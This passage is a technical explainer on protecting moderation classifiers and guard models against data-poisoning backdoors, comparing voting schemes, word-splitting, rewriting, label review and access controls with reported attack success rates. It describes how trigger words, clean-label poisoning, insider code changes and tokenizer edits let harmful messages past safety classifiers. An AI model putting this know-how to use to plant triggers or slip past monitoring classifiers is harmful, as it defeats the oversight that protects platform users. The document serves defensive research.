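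Windows also give a classifier more chances to be wrong. If each harmless window has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6 per cent for a 200-token message and 39 per cent for a 1,000-token message. The operator can raise the threshold to compensate, but the classifier will then miss more harmful windows. Windows also help an attacker who wants harmless text blocked. On a 200-token message with a logit of −2, the attacker needs a positive score of about 40 instead of about 400.

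### Why these limits don't carry over to transformers

Capping the length of embeddings would not have stopped the one-row attack on BERT, because Yang and colleagues kept the trigger's embedding at its original length.

An operator using an activation probe could cap the tokens' scores after the last layer, but a trigger can still change the verdict by lowering the other tokens' scores. As the calculation for probes showed, if it lowers them far enough, its own score doesn't need to be large, so no score has to come near the cap. Windows also fail if the trigger comes early enough to affect all of them.

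A method that works for any model has to keep the trigger out of the model's input. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does this by using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any word into a number, to assign each word in the vocabulary to one of, say, seven groups. The program splits each training text into seven fragments, one for each group's words, and gives each fragment the label of the whole text. It then trains one classifier on each group's fragments. It splits a new message in the same way, and the seven classifiers vote on the label.

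A trigger word is always assigned to the same group, so it can corrupt only one classifier, however many poisoned examples contain it. If the winning label has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, changing the verdict takes more than $(v_1 - v_2)/2$ trigger words, apart from a small correction for ties. With a vote of six to one, no two trigger words can change the verdict. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifiers work internally, so it holds for BERT as well as for an averaging model.

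Pei and colleagues measured the share of test texts that a classifier is guaranteed to label correctly, whatever trigger of a given size is inserted. On one dataset of tweets labelled toxic or normal, with seven groups and correctly labelled poison, the guaranteed accuracy was 83 per cent without a trigger, 64 per cent against one trigger word, 40 per cent against two and 15 per cent against three. These figures describe the worst case, but few platforms would accept them as their normal accuracy.

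A version without the proof lost less accuracy. It separates only suspicious words and gives each classifier the whole incoming message. With 10 per cent of the tweets poisoned, it reduced the success rate of a rare-word attack from 99.8 to 12.1 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 95.7 to 91.2 per cent. Chen and Dai's keyword filter left the success rate at 77.7 per cent in the same test. When the attacker knew the method and chose three trigger words from different groups, the success rate rose from 9.7 to 23.2 per cent.

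In all these tests on tweets, the attacker wanted normal tweets labelled toxic. Getting toxic tweets labelled normal may be easier, because splitting the words also keeps evidence of harm from most of the classifiers. If a slur is a tweet's only offensive word, six of the seven classifiers never receive it.

### Limiting the influence of one training example

Dividing up the training examples instead of the words gives a guarantee against any kind of poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a hash function to assign each example to one of many separate parts, train a classifier on each part, and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. An added example enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote, whatever it contains.

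Suppose 101 classifiers judge a message, and 80 vote "unsafe" and 21 "safe". If an attacker adds 29 poisoned examples and each changes a different classifier's vote to "safe", the result is still 51 to 50 for "unsafe", but a thirtieth could flip it. To withstand $k$ added examples, the verdict needs a lead of at least $2k + 1$ votes. Withstanding the 32 examples that were enough in the Anthropic study would require a lead of 65, such as 83 votes to 18. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one classifier's training data and the new version enter another's.

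The guarantee extends to triggers only if they don't work without the poisoned data, a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit. If a phrase makes even a classifier trained on clean data label a harmful message harmless, the vote can't prevent the error.

With more classifiers, the winning label can lead by more votes, but each classifier learns from less data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 classifiers reached 70 per cent accuracy, and at least half the test images were safe against the addition or removal of nine training examples. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 56 per cent, and at least half the images were safe against only five such changes. The weaker classifiers disagreed so often that the extra votes added no protection.

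Levine and Feizi's method guarantees little on text. Poisoning 1 per cent of the tweets in Pei and colleagues' experiments meant 58 poisoned examples, which requires at least 116 classifiers, each trained on about 50 tweets. In their tests, the method guaranteed the right label for 12 per cent of the tweets and for none of the film reviews or news articles. Dividing up the words guaranteed it for 62 per cent of the tweets, 39 per cent of the film reviews and 76 per cent of the news articles, but only against a single trigger word.

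Voting can protect much better in practice than the proof guarantees. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) planted a rare-word trigger in BERT by mislabelling poisoned texts, then trained with several defences.

| Defence | Film reviews: accuracy (%) | Film reviews: attack success (%) | Spam: accuracy (%) | Spam: attack success (%) |
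|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Vote of 5 classifiers | 94.0 | 76.2 | 97.5 | 60.2 |
| Vote of 100 classifiers | 87.8 | 16.8 | 95.5 | 12.9 |
| One classifier trained on the votes of 100 | 88.3 | 13.6 | 96.7 | 11.8 |

The undefended attack reached full success with fewer than 300 poisoned examples. Splitting the training data into 100 parts leaves each classifier with fewer than three of these on average, probably too few to plant a backdoor. With five parts, each classifier can get up to 60, and the attack mostly worked. This fits the finding that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples. The theorem has to assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a classifier, so 100 votes can guarantee a verdict against at most 50 such examples. Some of the attack's remaining successes against 100 classifiers are probably ordinary mistakes, since their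 combined vote was wrong on 12 per cent of clean reviews.

In the method in the last row of the table, the 100 classifiers relabel the whole training set, and one new classifier learns from the share of votes each label received. The operator then runs one model instead of 100, which takes less computation, but loses the guarantee because a poisoned example can now influence the new classifier through many labels at once.

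Later work has refined the method without removing its main limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting each example contribute to several classifiers in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting over separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from data as efficiently as possible. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets of the data with random noise, which yields guarantees against attackers who can change each example only slightly. Inserting a word isn't a slight change to a text, although it may change the pooled vector of a long text only slightly.

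Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended voting to language models that write whole answers. This is difficult because changing one word of an answer affects all the later ones. The simple rule about the lead still applies directly to a guard model, which outputs a single label. In tests of practical backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. Running many language models for each answer was slow, and fine-tuning only part of each model saved time but weakened the guarantee.

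Voting may take much less compute for classifiers with frozen embeddings. In another version of their method, Levine and Feizi learned one shared set of image features without using labels, then trained a separate linear classifier on the labels in each part of the training data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89 per cent with 1,000 classifiers and 91 per cent with 50. With 1,000, at least half the images were safe against 392 changed labels. A text classifier or activation probe could use the same arrangement, since 1,000 linear heads take little compute to run. The shared model has to be clean, however, because a backdoor in it can reach every classifier.

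### Rewriting the training text

Using a program to rewrite every training text before training may remove a rare trigger word. Gupta and Krishna translated the texts into French and back. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 35.3 per cent and accuracy fell to 89.9 per cent. On spam, the success rate fell from 99.9 to 19.4 per cent and accuracy fell to 96.7 per cent. Rewriting the reviews preserved more accuracy than the vote of 100 but let about twice as many attacks through. Rewriting only the incoming messages, with the poisoned classifier unchanged, was less effective, with success rates of 42.0 per cent on reviews and 22.1 per cent on spam.

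Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a newer version on four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each training text, a program finds similar texts in a collection of harmless ones and gives them to a language model as examples of safe phrasing. The language model then rewrites the training text. Averaged over five kinds of backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 74.6 to 30.7 per cent. Without the harmless examples, it fell only to 40.2 per cent. In a timing test on the largest model, the whole process took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7.

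A success rate of 31 per cent is still high for moderation, where senders can try again. The method is also meant to turn harmful training text into harmless text, which isn't a problem for chat models, but a moderation classifier needs harmful examples to learn from. Rewriting for a classifier would have to remove odd words and keep the harmful meaning, as translation roughly does. A faithful translation might still preserve a trigger that has a meaning, such as a claim of official permission.

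### Access, review and provenance

Unlike voting and rewriting, the controls that follow are recommendations, and the case for them rests on how the attacks work. Bowers and colleagues suggest that AI companies restrict internal access to a classifier's fine-tuning data, but they did not test this. They also point out that an insider could put the backdoor in the code around the classifier, with an instruction to let through any message containing a certain string. Restricting access to the data would not prevent this, so an operator has reason to limit and log changes to the weights and the code as well.

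Reviewing labels can work even when poisoned examples are rare. Suppose a dataset of 33,000 examples includes 32 that an attacker has mislabelled, and a separate classifier checks them all. If it disagrees with the labels on 2 per cent of the unpoisoned examples, it flags about 660 of them. If it also flags most of the 32 poisoned examples, reviewers can find those by reading fewer than 700 texts. They can start with apparently harmful texts labelled "harmless", because an attacker needs such examples to get harmful messages through. Bowers and colleagues mention automated checks of the whole dataset and reviews of each change, but leave both to future work.

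Reviewing the training data and red-teaming the model may reinforce each other. In Bowers and colleagues' experiments, one technique that made the backdoor harder for red-teamers to notice needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32, which makes the poisoning easier for reviewers to find. A reviewer who reads 300 random examples out of about 33,500 has a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 256.

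An attacker can get past a label check by poisoning only texts whose labels are correct. Gupta and Krishna found that this typically takes eight to ten times as many poisoned texts as using mislabelled ones. In the spam filter it took more than 10,000, and accuracy fell to 52.5 per cent, which any test would reveal. They also found a way to reduce the number to about a fifth, so a label check makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

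*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) presents a method for estimating the smallest number of training labels an attacker would have to change to reverse a linear classifier's verdict on a particular text. A verdict that depends on only two or three labels is worth reviewing. The method applies to attacks on one verdict at a time and doesn't cover triggers.

An operator who downloads weights can compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the one the developer published. The check has to include the tokenizer's dictionary, since Huang and colleagues planted their attack there without changing the weights. It can detect changes made after publication, but not a backdoor planted by the publisher.

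### A second classifier

A second classifier helps if the attacker hasn't backdoored it too. Suppose a trigger gets every harmful message past the first classifier, while the second doesn't respond to the trigger and misses 10 per cent of harmful messages. If the platform blocks whatever either one flags, 10 per cent of harmful messages containing the trigger get through. If each classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, together they wrongly flag at most 2 per cent.

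Averaging the two classifiers' logits has the same weakness as averaging token scores. If the backdoored classifier gives −20 and the clean one gives 5, the average is −7.5 and the message passes. Even with both logits capped at ±6, the average is −0.5 and the message still passes. If the second classifier runs only when the first flags a message, as in Anthropic's production system, a trigger that stops the first from flagging the message also stops the second from running.

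The two classifiers also need separate origins. If both start from the same downloaded model, learn from the same labels or depend on the same employee, one act of tampering can affect both. An operator who can't run the second classifier on all traffic could run it on a random sample and save the messages that it flags but the first classifier rates as clearly safe. If somebody is using a trigger, it should appear repeatedly in those messages.
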